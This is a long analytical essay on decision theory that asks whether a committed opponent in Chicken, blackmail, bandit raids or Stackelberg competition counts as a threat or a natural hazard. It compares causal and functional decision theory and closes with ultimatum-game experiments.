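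Whether a prediction depends on the agent's policy is determined by what the predictor looks at. If it looks only at age, sex and education, changing how the agent decides won't change the prediction. If it watches the agent's eye movements, body language or brain activity, it may notice the change. A prediction can therefore be accurate without depending on the policy at all. Suppose the committer throws out its steering wheel whenever it meets an elderly driver, and elderly drivers do usually swerve. The committer will usually be right, but an elderly driver who resolves never to swerve will meet just as many cars without steering wheels as before.

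A single encounter can combine a natural hazard with an act that depends on the target's policy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either her house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. If she is someone who pays, the letter is good news, because she gets it only when her house is sound. But whether the house has termites doesn't depend on her policy, so paying can't prevent them, and causal and functional decision theorists both refuse.

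The letter also shows that an average can hide dependence. If the chance of termites is *t*, a homeowner who pays gets the letter with probability 1 − *t* and one who refuses gets it with probability *t*. The average dependence is the difference, 1 − 2*t*, which is zero when *t* is one half. Yet her policy still completely determines whether the letter comes, since in a sound house it comes only if she pays and in an infested house only if she refuses. To avoid this problem, we have to hold background facts such as the termites fixed when we compare the two policies.

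### Why the act comes too late

After the committer has thrown out its wheel, the wheel is missing with probability 1 whether the target swerves or drives straight, so the dependence on the target's act is zero. The dependence on the target's policy may still be as high as one. This combination creates the puzzle, which doesn't arise for a boulder because both dependences are zero.

Causal models of games can describe the combination precisely. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses diagrams that include each player's acts and payoffs and the rules by which players choose, with links showing which rules depend on which. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, a 2024 follow-up, explains that such models allow both pre-policy and post-policy queries. In a pre-policy query we change something before the players select their policies, so that they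 can adapt, and in a post-policy query we change it afterwards. If we turn the target into a refuser before the committer has chosen, the committer keeps its steering wheel, but if we make the target drive straight afterwards, the cars collide.

Binding also explains why decision theorists disagree more about this case than about ordinary bluffing. A blackmailer who can still change his mind may drop the matter when the target refuses, because carrying out the threat would hurt him too. The target's act can still affect what he does, so a causal decision theorist can refuse him on ordinary grounds. Once a committer has bound itself, the target's act can no longer affect the committer's course, even though the target's policy influenced the decision to bind.

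### The argument for treating it as a hazard

The case for swerving goes like this:

1. The committer has thrown out its wheel and can no longer change course.
2. Nothing the target does now can restore the wheel or alter the committer's reasons for removing it.
3. A rational agent compares the effects of the acts still open to it.
4. Swerving leaves the target with −1, and driving straight leaves it with −100.
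5. So the target should swerve, as it would step out of a boulder's way.

This argument does not depend on the committer's motives. The target should respond to a driver who threw away the steering wheel as they would to one whose wheel rusted off, unless refusing to yield would build a useful reputation.

We also don't usually think that someone should stay in danger because of how the danger arose. A man who sets his bedroom on fire by smoking in bed should have behaved differently earlier, but he should still leave the house.

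The comparison with the fire is not exact, however, because the missing wheel depends on the disposition that the target is about to act on. The fire depended on his smoking but not on his readiness to run from fires. If he had been determined to stay in bed whatever happened, the house would still have caught fire.

### The argument for treating it as a threat

The case for driving straight starts before the wheel came off:

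1. The committer removed its wheel because it predicted that the target would swerve.
2. The prediction tracks the target's policy, so the committer would have kept its wheel if the policy had been to drive straight.
3. A policy of swerving therefore produces cars without wheels, and a policy of driving straight prevents them.
4. A rational agent acts on the policy with the best results, including its effects on what others do when they predict it.
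5. Swerving leaves the target with −1, while a policy of driving straight gets it the coin toss, worth 2. So the target should drive straight.

Both sides can accept that the committer removed the steering wheel because they predicted the other driver would swerve, and that the wheel can't be put back. The two sides disagree about whether a rational agent compares the acts still open to it or the policies it might have had.

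Even a causal decision theorist can agree that the missing wheel differs from a boulder. Yudkowsky and Soares show this by imagining that she is offered the chance to bind herself in advance, either to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem or to give up smoking in a world where a lesion causes both cancer and the love of smoking. She would accept the first offer because it would lead the predictor to fill the box, but reject the second because it would not affect the lesion. Likewise, before the race she would gladly bind herself to drive straight at committers who discard their wheels, but not at boulders.

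A causal decision theorist can therefore call the missing wheel a threat and still swerve. She thinks the target can use the classification to judge which promises would have been worth making, but not to decide what to do if it didn't make them.

Logical decision theorists have to accept some strange advice. Suppose a burglar starts a real fire because he predicts that the man in bed will run outside and leave the house unguarded. If the burglar's predictions are good enough, and the man values his possessions enough compared with the risk of dying, then by the theorists' reasoning he should stay in bed. A defender of that reasoning would say that burglars hardly ever set fire to the house of a man who would stay. This is true, but if one does, the man still risks dying by following the advice.

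### The robot and the field

Something that cannot make decisions can still have been built to extract concessions. Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game*, an encyclopedia entry last updated in 2016, considers this possibility in a simple bargaining game. One player proposes how to split $10. If the other player accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the responder is a robot whose code rejects every offer that gives it less than $9.

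A proposer who follows causal decision theory offers $9, since $1 is better than nothing. Yudkowsky thinks this is a mistake if the proposer believes that somebody designed the robot, because other agents could then rewrite themselves as equally simple programs and collect $9 each. He suggests offering the $9 with a probability of at most 55 percent, which gives the robot an average of $4.95, slightly less than an even split. But a farmer should not reject a poor harvest as an unfair split, because the field would have produced the same amount whatever the farmer thought of unfair splits.

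Neither the robot nor the field can respond to an argument, but giving in to robots encourages people to build them, while accepting poor harvests does not make fields less fertile. Whether something was designed is only a rough guide to this difference. If an engineer mistyped the robot's minimum as $9 when she meant $4, the robot was designed, but its minimum would still have been $9 if every proposer had a policy of refusing. Someone can also exploit a policy of giving in without designing anything, by choosing the available robot with the highest minimum.

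The robot example also shows why the target's policy has to cover more than the committer it currently faces. Yudkowsky is concerned about a proposer that lets simple programs have unfair shares. Any agent able to rewrite itself as a simple program could exploit that rule, even if it knew nothing else about the proposer.

### Committers that look like boulders

An online discussion of threats returned to the road version of the same problem. One participant, defending logical decision theory, recommended treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other player who makes the same demand. The stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the response, but people would throw fewer stones if the response ignored what was inside them.

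Another participant objected that a driver obviously should swerve when a boulder rolls towards the car. The driver should also avoid a charging animal too stupid to predict anyone's policy. But if drivers make these exceptions, an agent can gain by making itself look like a boulder or an animal. It could also avoid modelling other people in any detail, so that nobody could say it had responded to their policies.

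The defender answered that the right response depends on whether giving way brings more boulders. If it doesn't, even a logical decision theorist swerves. If someone turned into a boulder because they expected drivers to swerve, the boulder is a threat. On this view, it is a threat even if the person didn't have logical decision theorists in mind and only expected some of the drivers they might meet to give way. Paying rent is different, the defender said, because a landlord evicts people who don't pay in order to let the flat to someone who will. Tenants therefore have a reason to pay that has nothing to do with giving in to threats.

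This answer assumes that the target can see through the disguise. A target that can't tell committers from rocks must use the same policy for both. Compared with the ordinary race, swerving lowers the target's payoff by 3 and crashing lowers it by 102. Suppose that a target who swerves would meet *m* disguised committers for every real rock, and that a target who refuses would meet none. For each real rock, swerving then loses 3(1 + *m*) and refusing loses 102, so refusing is better only if *m* is above 33. If *m* is below 33, the logical decision theorist swerves for rocks and committers alike, so a good enough disguise wins a concession even from a target that would refuse if it knew the truth.

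One participant pointed out that instead of making oneself unable to compromise, a person can send a representative who, like a boulder, cannot be bargained with. Companies do something similar when they give customer service staff no authority to negotiate and tell them to send complainants away with nothing. Another participant replied that whoever benefits from a concession still counts as an agent, no matter what they send to collect it, so the target should consider why the company gave its staff no authority rather than the staff's inability to compromise.

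### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz rejects the idea that these histories bear on the choice. *On Functional Decision Theory* asks readers to imagine being blackmailed over an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public. They can keep it secret by paying the blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victims are certain that they will never face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theorists reply that people who refuse are unlikely to face blackmail. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," because these victims are already being blackmailed.

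Schwarz accepts that a disposition to refuse blackmail can be useful, and that an engineer who wanted to build an agent with a successful life might have good reason to include it. But he doesn't infer that refusing is rational for someone who already faces blackmail. In a later comment under the review, he says that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right. In Chicken, this means the target would have done well to have a refusing disposition before the race. If it lacks one, it should swerve, and if it has one, the disposition will make it irrationally stay on course when swerving would avoid a crash.

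He also denies that the engineer has to build a functional decision theorist, since she could instead build a causal decision theorist with a vengeful streak or a strong sense of pride. In Chicken, a driver who values not giving in to an opponent at more than 99 will drive straight at the car without a wheel, because doing so now has the best consequences by the driver's own values. If the pride concerns only people, the same driver will still swerve for rocks. A commenter on the review complained that this confuses goals with strategies, since it changes what an agent wants in order to get it to choose better. The proposal works for agents whose desires someone can design, but it is no use as advice to an agent that wants only the payoffs in the table.

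### The logical decision theorist's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares would question whether Schwarz should hold the prediction fixed when imagining a different decision. If the committer predicts well, they would argue, doing so is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They don't think the decision sends a signal into the past.

For the same reason, they don't accept the argument that swerving is better no matter how the committer came to act. Swerving gives the better result in every case only if we hold the prediction fixed. If we let the prediction change with the target's decision, refusing to swerve does better. The theories compare options differently, so anyone who appeals to the option that "wins in every case" is already assuming one of them.

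They also question whether an agent needs a promise, a disposition or a vengeful streak. If it would be rational to bind oneself in advance, they argue, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had done so. Actual promises take foresight and sometimes considerable resources, and nobody can make one for every situation. They add that a causal decision theorist who could rewrite herself would stop following causal decision theory in future encounters, and they are reluctant to call a theory rational if, by its own standards, its followers should abandon it. Some causal decision theorists accept that rational agents may have reason to make themselves irrational.

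Neither side can settle the matter by comparing payoffs, because they start from different points in time. Schwarz prefers to compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about. If the problem begins with the wheel already on the road, a target who swerves gets −1 and one who drives straight gets −100. The functional decision theorist starts before the committer makes its prediction, when a policy of swerving is worth −1 and one of driving straight is worth 2. Schwarz says that neither party can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

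He adds that someone might set out to punish functional decision theorists, and that an engineer who expected this would be unwise to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory is safe from such a person, but they distinguish punishing people for their theory from responding to what they are likely to do. A committer that discards its wheel because the other driver is likely to swerve would do the same to any driver with that policy, whatever theory the driver followed.

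More argument about the missing wheel may not resolve this disagreement. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, an essay defending the theory, argues that if agent and predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, the right choice in Newcomb's problem must be to take one box. But Schwarz can accept that the committer would have predicted differently if the target had been a different sort of driver. He denies that this gives the target a reason to crash.

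### How good the prediction must be

The hazard argument does not depend on how accurately the committer predicts. If only the acts still open to the target matter, the target should swerve whether the committer predicted perfectly or guessed. But a critic who wants to show a refuser making a harmful mistake must assume the committer is fallible, because a perfect predictor never throws out its steering wheel against a refuser. A commenter on Schwarz's review made this point, objecting that the supposed failures of functional decision theory were logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who sometimes get it wrong.

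The threat argument works only if those errors are rare. In Chicken, a policy of yielding is worth 2 − 3*y* and a policy of refusing is worth 2 − 102*n*, so refusing is better if *y* is more than 34 times *n*. The difference between the two chances can show that a commitment responds to the target's policy, but whether refusing is worth the risk depends on their ratio. If *y* is 0.1 and *n* is zero, the difference is only 0.1, but refusing is better because the refuser never crashes. If *y* is 0.9 and *n* is 0.1, the difference is 0.8, but refusing is worth −8.2 and yielding is worth −0.7.

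Newcomb's problem requires much less accuracy. Sjölander finds that leaving the small sum behind does better on average if the dependence is above the ratio of the small sum to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning program on a version in which the predictor's accuracy can vary. At an accuracy of 0.5 the predictor only guesses, and the best policy is to take both boxes, but above about 0.55 it is better to take one. The dependence in this model is twice the accuracy minus one, so the best policy changes at a dependence of only about 0.1.

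If a committer in Chicken makes errors in the same way, refusing becomes the better policy only above an accuracy of 102/105, or about 97 percent. The threshold is this high because a driver who refuses a committer that has misjudged them gets −100 instead of −1, whereas someone who leaves the small sum behind loses only that sum if the predictor has misjudged them.

The amount at stake matters in blackmail too. Another commenter on Schwarz's review compared two blackmailers who could each do $100,000 of damage, one demanding $99,000 and the other $1. Refusing the larger demand is the better policy if refusers face blackmail less than 99 percent as often as payers do. Refusing the $1 demand is better only if refusers face it less than one hundred-thousandth as often. So functional decision theory often agrees with Schwarz that one should pay $1 to an ordinary, error-prone blackmailer. Schwarz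 replied that the theory would still recommend refusing even that demand if the blackmailer were reliable enough. He is right, and in that case the two sides disagree even when they assume the same accuracy for the blackmailer's predictions.

These thresholds can make a small fact seem too important. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* lists "implausible discontinuities" among its objections to the theory. For example, suppose the committer in the missing wheel case always acts against drivers who yield. If it also acts against 2.9 percent of refusers, a logical decision theorist drives straight and crashes. If it acts against 3 percent, she swerves and loses 1. Once she sees the car, it's hard to believe that a tenth of a percentage point could justify the difference between crashing and swerving. Before the race, however, refusing is worth −0.96 in the first case and −1.06 in the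 second, while yielding is worth −1 in both. The jump appears only if we judge her choice from the moment the wheel is gone, as causal decision theorists do.

If half of all drivers yield and a committer predicts both kinds of driver equally well, only accurate committers have reason to throw out their steering wheels. Under these assumptions, the chance that a predicted swerve will happen equals the committer's accuracy. The tactic is worthwhile only if that chance is above 97 percent, and against a committer that accurate, refusing to yield is the target's better policy.

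The hope fails if most other drivers yield. Suppose 95 percent of drivers yield and the committer judges each kind correctly 80 percent of the time. When it predicts a swerve, it is right almost 99 percent of the time, mainly because most drivers swerve. The committer therefore gains by throwing out its steering wheel whenever it predicts a swerve, even though it will also do so against one refuser in five. A policy of refusing is then worth −18.4 to the target and a policy of yielding is worth −0.4, even though the dependence is 0.6. The target does better to yield, although the commitment responds to its policy, because so many other drivers yield that the committer gains even with this error rate.

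A logical decision theorist may answer that the other drivers' choices are not independent of hers. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) discusses a predictor that has no model of the agent and relies on how past participants behaved. Those participants also had some way of deciding, so an agent who imagines her own procedure giving a different answer might imagine them choosing differently too, which would change what the predictor expects of her. On the road, she would have to imagine many of the yielding drivers refusing along with her, which makes sense only to the extent that they reason as she does. If they swerve out of habit or panic, she can infer nothing about their choices from her own, and the committer's prediction stays the same.

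## Hard cases between threat and hazard

### A committer that knows only the averages

Suppose a committer never studies individual drivers. It has heard that almost everyone swerves for a car that can't turn, so it throws out its steering wheel before it knows whom it will meet. As before, the tactic is worth using only if the chance of meeting a driver who yields is above about 97 percent. With 1,000 drivers, each equally likely to be the one it meets, the committer will discard its wheel if no more than 28 would refuse to swerve, and keep it if 29 or more would.

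The committer's decision does not normally depend on what any single driver does. If one driver becomes a refuser and nobody else does, the committer still removes the wheel, so the commitment is by definition a natural hazard to her. But the committer removes the wheel only because of how drivers in general behave, and 29 refusals would be enough to keep it on the car, so the commitment is a threat to the drivers as a group.

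Defenders of logical decision theory class this commitment as a threat because the committer expected some drivers to swerve. They are right about its origin, but it doesn't follow that a lone driver should refuse. Her refusal makes a difference only if exactly 28 others already refuse. She then gains 3, but if fewer than 28 refuse, she loses 99, so she would have to be about 97 percent sure of being the twenty-ninth. A voter who hopes to decide an election has a similar problem, though a wasted vote is a much smaller loss than a crash.

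Her position improves if other drivers reason as she does and would also refuse, since they need to make up only 3 percent of drivers to deter the committer. This works only if the committer's figures reflect how those drivers currently decide. If it relies on last year's figures, this year's refusals will influence next year's committers, so the drivers who refuse now will crash and later drivers will benefit.

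### Harming refusers so that others keep paying

A committer that studies each target may still care about the average driver if other drivers are watching. LessWrong users have discussed this possibility using the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, which adds a third option, Nuke, to Cooperate and Defect. If either player chooses Nuke, both get −100. *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which credits Yudkowsky with the model, describes blackmail in this game as a policy in which a Baron defects if a Countess cooperates and nukes if she does anything else. Once she is convinced of this policy, her best reply is to cooperate and let him exploit her.

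Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent shouldn't be vulnerable to such treatment. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, quotes his argument that an agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, since it could easily behave like one. Nobody would have a reason to nuke a rock that always defects, because the rock would never cooperate in response. A player's only reason to adopt the Baron's policy is that they expect the other player to give in. So an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who want to punish particular decision algorithms and will accept a loss to do it.

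The post's author replies by imagining a blackmailer who does have a reason to nuke the rock, because he wants his other victims to keep believing that surrender is their best option. If he spared rocks, those victims could escape by becoming rocks, so he nukes one occasionally and accepts the loss. He has in effect become a rock that always takes the aggressive option. The author asks whether a logical decision theorist would still refuse him.

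In Chicken, a crash lowers the committer's payoff by 102 compared with the coin toss, and a driver who yields raises it by 3. A crash is therefore worthwhile if it makes more than 34 other drivers yield who would otherwise have refused. Suppose a committer will meet 1,000 drivers, of whom 100 start out as refusers, and the rest would also refuse if they saw that refusers were safe. If it crashes into 20 refusers and the other 980 drivers then yield, it loses 2,040 and gains 2,940. If the crashes deter none of the refusers and it hits all 100, it loses 10,200 and gains only 2,700 from the 900 who yield.

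In this case, a policy of refusing doesn't protect the target, even though the committer has studied her and predicted her correctly, because it removes its wheel based on what it expects the onlookers to do. Her policy has no effect on that decision, so if she considers only her own payoffs, she should swerve, as she would for a boulder. But the committer wants her refusal to end badly so that others will see it, and most people would call that a threat against her as well as against them.

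Yudkowsky's exception doesn't quite cover this committer. The committer doesn't object to any particular decision algorithm, since it would treat a real rock the same way, and it expects to gain. His claim that nobody has a reason to nuke a rock is correct when there are no onlookers. With enough onlookers, an agent that can give way gets −1 in Chicken and a rock gets −100. The agent still does better than the rock, as he says it should, but only because it can respond to threats, an ability he thinks it shouldn't want.

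The best reply in defense of refusing is that the onlookers are also targets. A committer that removes its wheel for everyone needs more than 97 percent of drivers to yield, as does one that knows only the averages. If the committer knows that 3 percent of drivers will never give way, it has no reason to start. If it doesn't know, those drivers have to crash before it learns, and the other 97 percent get the coin toss back without having risked anything.

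Law enforcement can have the same structure. A tax office may spend more on prosecuting one evader than it will recover from him, because it wants other people to keep paying. Few people would call this a protection racket. To distinguish the two, we need a view about what people owe, and the pattern of dependence doesn't provide one.

### A prediction that was wrong

So far the committers have either predicted their targets correctly or not tried to predict them individually. Suppose instead that the committer studies a driver, concludes that she will swerve, and throws out its own steering wheel, but she is a refuser.

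Two versions of the test for origin give different answers in this case. Under the first, the missing wheel is a threat because the committer would have kept its wheel had it predicted refusal. The second version is whether the committer would have kept its wheel had her policy been to refuse. It would not have, because that was her policy and the wheel is gone. The two versions are easy to confuse because they agree when predictions follow policies closely.

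It matters why the committer wrongly predicted that the driver would swerve. If the committer usually recognizes a driver's policy but made a mistake this time, her policy of refusing still protects her in most encounters. But the committer may have mistaken her for her brother, who always swerves. In that case, no policy of hers would have changed what the committer did, though the committer would have acted differently if her brother's policy had been to refuse. The missing steering wheel is a threat meant for him that she faces by accident, and for her it works like a hazard.

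The rule "refuse threats, but swerve if the committer has made a mistake" defeats itself. If she really does refuse threats, a responsive committer removes its steering wheel only when it has mispredicted her, so every removal counts as a mistake. She would therefore swerve every time, and a committer that knew her rule could count on it.

A narrower exception might work, in which she swerves only for mistakes that have nothing to do with her own policy, such as confusing her with her brother. But a committer that knew who she was could shout her brother's name as it drove towards her. The exception is safe only if such evidence is hard to fake. Otherwise committers will fake it because she gives way to it, which makes the shouted name part of the threat.

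### Several motives at once

A committer may also have reasons for binding itself that are unrelated to the target. Suppose a collector will pay the committer *B* for its steering wheel, in addition to whatever it gets from the race. If the committer is certain the target will refuse, selling the wheel leaves it with *B* − 100, compared with 2 from the coin toss, so it sells only if *B* is above 102. For any smaller sum, a committer that predicts perfectly will keep its wheel when it meets a refuser, so whether it commits depends entirely on the target's policy.

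Most committers can't be certain that the target will swerve, and for them even a small side benefit makes a difference. The committer sells its wheel if the chance that the target will swerve is above (102 − *B*)/105, where *B* is what the collector pays. That threshold is about 97 percent without a collector, about 50 percent if he pays 50, and about 11 percent if he pays 90. The committer would still rather keep its wheel before meeting a known refuser, but with a collector it sells on much weaker evidence that the target will swerve, so refusers will meet more cars without wheels. A second motive can thus make refusing a bad policy well before it is strong enough to explain the commitment by itself.

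The target often won't know how strong the other motive was. Let *r* be the chance that the committer would have removed the wheel even if it had predicted refusal, and assume that it always removes the wheel for drivers who yield. The dependence is then 1 − *r*. With the payoffs in Chicken, refusing is the better policy only if *r* is below 1/34, or about 3 percent. If *r* is 5 percent, the dependence is 0.95 and the target should still swerve.

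Nozick's condition and the test of responsiveness give different results when each motive would have been enough on its own. Suppose the collector pays 110, and the committer also hopes that the missing wheel will frighten the target. The committer would have sold the wheel even without that hope, so the commitment is not responsive, and a policy of refusing would not have prevented it. But part of the committer's reason for selling was to make driving straight worse for the target, which is enough for a threat on Nozick's account. Nozick's classification seems right for deciding whether the target has a complaint against the committer, but the collector's payment matters more for working out what the target's policy can prevent.

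A committer that knows its motive affects whether the target pays will want to appear to have motives other than getting paid. The target can test whether those motives are real by looking at how the committer behaves when it has nobody to frighten. Suppose a driver in a game of chicken removes his steering wheel and says he did it to sell the wheel. He is more believable if he also sells steering wheels on days when there is no race than if he found a collector that morning.

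### Sending someone who cannot negotiate

A committer can cut off incoming communication instead of giving up its own choices. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online review of Schelling's book, retells one of his examples as a story about two people who will share a prize once they meet. One announces over the radio that he is on a hill and that his set can transmit but not receive. The other spends two days crossing rocks and streams to reach him. After they split the prize, the traveler learns that his partner broke the radio on purpose.

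If the radio had broken by accident, the walk would have been just as long. But under the test for origin, the accident would be a hazard, while the deliberate damage is probably a threat, because he would hardly have broken his radio if he had expected his partner to stay put. Once the radio is broken, she also can't tell him that she refuses, so her policy can influence him only if he knows about it before he breaks the radio.

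Businesses use the same tactic when they hand their customers' unpaid bills to a collection agency. Schelling points out that the firm can then send demands to its debtors without having to hear their pleas. The agency's employees may have no power to accept less than the full sum. A target who looks into the firm's reasons may find that it had one reason for sending somebody and another for denying that person the power to accept less.

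A shop may forbid its staff to give refunds because they used to give them to their friends. If it would have kept the ban even for customers who never take no for an answer, the ban is closer to a hazard for them, even though a person designed it. If it would have let the staff make exceptions for such customers, the ban relies on other customers giving up. Someone may also choose a delegate because of the target's policy, even if that policy didn't shape the delegate. For example, a lawyer may have been stubborn since childhood, but a client may have hired him because the target tends to give way to stubborn people.

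Debt collection is a hard case because the verdict depends on when we imagine the lender predicting that the borrower will never pay. Suppose a woman borrows $100, can afford to repay it and doesn't, so the lender sends a collection agency. If the lender had predicted when the payment fell due that she would never give in, it might have written off the debt and not hired the agency. The agency's visit leaves her worse off than that, so it counts as a threat. But if the lender had predicted this before making the loan, she would never have had the $100, and having to repay it leaves her no worse off than that. For a loan the earlier date seems right, because the money and the promise to return it were parts of one bargain.

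### Bandits who would otherwise take everything

The timing of the prediction matters even more when the committer could take what it wants by force. Suppose bandits arrive at a farm that has 100 sacks of wheat and demand half. If the farmers refuse, the bandits will kill them and take all of it, but lose the equivalent of 80 sacks in injuries and ammunition. They would rather have 50 sacks without a fight than a net gain of 20 with one, but they would rather have 20 than nothing, so they will attack anyone who refuses.

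Under Schelling's definition this is a warning, because the bandits would have reason to carry out the attack anyway. It also isn't a threat if the test is whether the demand leaves the farmers worse off than if the bandits had predicted refusal, because bandits who predicted refusal on reaching the farm would have attacked at once. The farmers are much better off for having the option to pay, just as the slave in Nozick's example was better off for being able to avoid his beating. Yet most people would say the farmers have been threatened.

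Whether the demand is a threat depends partly on the cost of the fight. If it were 120 sacks instead of 80, an attack would leave the bandits 20 sacks worse off, and they would rather go home than carry it out. The demand would then be a threat by Schelling's definition and by the test of responsiveness, assuming that they came only because they expected payment. The farmers may not know what a fight would cost the bandits, although the bandits do.

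Suppose the bandits use up another 30 sacks travelling to the farm. They then gain 20 sacks (50 − 30) from farmers who pay and lose 10 (20 − 30) on farmers who refuse. They would not set out if they knew the farmers would refuse, but they will still attack if they learn this only at the gate. The demand resembles a hazard at that point, because refusing cannot prevent the attack. Before the bandits leave camp, however, whether they come at all depends on the farmers' policy.

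The camp is the better place to apply the test when choosing a policy, provided that the bandits know something about the farmers before they leave. But the farmers must consider what happens when the bandits are misinformed. If they value their lives at 900 sacks, they lose the equivalent of 1,000 sacks when they refuse an actual demand and 50 when they pay, so refusing is the better policy only if farmers who pay get more than 20 times as many visits as farmers who refuse.

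Bandits who would never fight can also pretend that they would. In online discussions of this case, one participant complained that a policy of refusing threats becomes far less simple if it makes an exception for robbers who really would kill. Such an exception gives every robber a reason to appear willing to kill. If the farmers ignore future visits, they should refuse only when they are more than 95 percent sure that the bandits are bluffing.

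Real bandits often come back, which changes the calculation again. New Lines Magazine's *Rice Farming Brought Prosperity to Northwestern Nigeria. Then the Bandits Came* describes armed men who arrived on motorcycles at a farm in Sokoto State in April 2021, holding one of the farmer's neighbours at gunpoint, to collect late payments of what they claimed were taxes for protection. A gang that lives on regular payments loses income when it kills a farmer who might have paid later, so its threat to kill him is more likely to be a bluff. But the gang may still kill one farmer to keep his neighbours paying.

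### A firm that moves first

A responsive commitment need not be as objectionable as a bandit's or a reckless driver's. In economics, a standard example of such a commitment is a firm that decides how much to produce before its rival does. Suppose two firms sell the same product at no cost to themselves, and the price is 1 − *Q*, where *Q* is their total output. A firm that expects its rival to produce *x* does best by producing (1 − *x*)/2. If they choose at the same time, each therefore produces 1/3.

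If one firm, the leader, commits to producing 1/2 before the other firm, the follower, decides, the follower's best reply is to produce 1/4. The follower could instead produce 1/3, as it would have if both firms had chosen at the same time.

| | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose together and produce 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Leader produces 1/2, follower adapts with 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
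| Leader produces 1/2, follower holds to 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/18 |

By the test that made removing the steering wheel a threat, this is also a threat, though economists call it leadership. Like the driver, the leader relies on the other party's policy. If the leader expected the follower to keep producing 1/3, it would earn 1/12 by producing 1/2 and 1/9 by producing 1/3, so it would not commit itself to 1/2. The follower also earns less, 1/16, than the 1/9 it would have earned if the leader had predicted refusal.

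The follower has a better case for refusing than the driver does. Against a leader that has already committed, a follower that holds to 1/3 earns only 1/144 less than one that adapts. If the follower were known to hold firm, the leader would not commit, and the follower would earn 7/144 more than by adapting to a committed leader. If the leader misjudges followers who refuse as often as those who adapt, refusing is the better policy once the leader's accuracy is above 8/15, or about 53 percent, compared with about 97 percent in Chicken. A follower using logical decision theory would therefore refuse even if the leader's predictions were only slightly better than guesses.

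The leader risks much less than the driver. If it can only choose between committing to 1/2 and competing on equal terms, it should commit when it is more than two-thirds sure that the follower will adapt. If the follower doesn't adapt, the leader earns 1/12 instead of 1/9, a quarter less. This difference in stakes explains why the driver's tactic frightens people and the leader's doesn't, but the size of a loss doesn't change what caused it.

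A more promising difference is that the leader might have produced 1/2 without thinking about the follower. A firm with no rival would produce exactly that amount, whereas a driver on an empty road has no reason to throw out the steering wheel. The match between the leader's output and that of a firm with no rival is partly luck, since it depends on a straight-line relation between quantity and price and on the absence of rising costs. It also depends on what ignoring the follower means. A leader that forgot the follower existed would produce 1/2, but one that knew the follower would produce 1/3 and thought nothing could influence this would produce 1/3.

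Customers gain from leadership as well. The price falls from 1/3 to 1/4, and customers gain more than the two firms together lose. Removing a steering wheel, by contrast, only moves value from one driver to the other. The customers' gain is a good reason for a government to allow leadership, but it doesn't help the follower, which has lost almost half its profit because the leader expected it to adapt.

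People's views about what each side is entitled to probably best explain the difference in vocabulary. Most people think a firm may sell as much as it likes, and that its rival has no right to a third of the market. But they don't think a driver may risk a fatal crash to win a concession. Under a moral baseline like Wertheimer's, only the driver makes a threat. The payoffs alone give no reason to put the two tactics in different categories.

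Output can also vary by small amounts, unlike the choice to throw away a steering wheel. The leader would have produced 1/3 even against a follower it expected to hold firm, so only the remaining 1/6 depends on the follower's policy. If the leader isn't sure what the follower will do, it can commit to an output in between. Let *p* be the chance that the follower adapts instead of holding to 1/3. The leader's best output is then 1/2 − (1 − *p*)/(3(2 − *p*)), which rises smoothly from 1/3 when *p* is zero to 1/2 when *p* is one. At even odds it is 7/18, which is 1/18 more than if the leader were sure the follower would hold firm. Dependence on the target's policy therefore comes in degrees, and no level of output marks the point where ordinary competition becomes a threat.

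## How people answer the same bad offer from a person and from chance

Decision theorists disagree about whether a target should care how a bad offer came about. Experimenters have tested whether people do care, mainly with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and both players get nothing if the responder refuses.

Real responders reject some offers above zero, though a responder who wanted only money and would never meet the proposer again would accept them all. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* that proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, which responders almost always accept, but that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 percent. Yudkowsky's figures for a $10 sum are a little higher, with 96 percent of responders accepting $5, 45 percent accepting $3 and 20 percent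 accepting $1. At those rates, a proposer made $4.80 on average by offering $5 and $1.80 by offering $1.

People who reject $1 may dislike the small sum or the person who offered it. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, separated these explanations by having a random device set some of the offers. Responders accepted small offers more often when the device set them than when another participant did. A reputation for refusing doesn't raise the device's offers, so they are natural hazards, like a poor harvest.

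### The same split with a different alternative

People respond differently to the same offer depending on whether the proposer could have made a fairer one. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested this with a game in which the proposer has only two options. One is always 8/2, which gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the other changes from game to game. Responders rejected 8/2 much more often when the alternative was 5/5 than when it was 10/0. In the 10/0 game, 9 percent rejected 8/2, though a later study by Sutter found a rate of almost 28 percent.

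Because of this discrepancy, Güney and Newell repeated the experiment with 50 psychology students in Sydney (*Fairness overrides reputation*, 2013). Each student played all four games as a responder and decided whether to accept each possible offer before learning which one the proposer had made. In a further experiment with 45 people, the proposer had no control over which of the two splits was offered. The table gives the percentage of responders who rejected 8/2.

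| Proposer's other option | Proposer chose | Proposer had no control |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60 | 37 |
| 2/8 | 42 | 33 |
| 10/0 | 18 | 15 |
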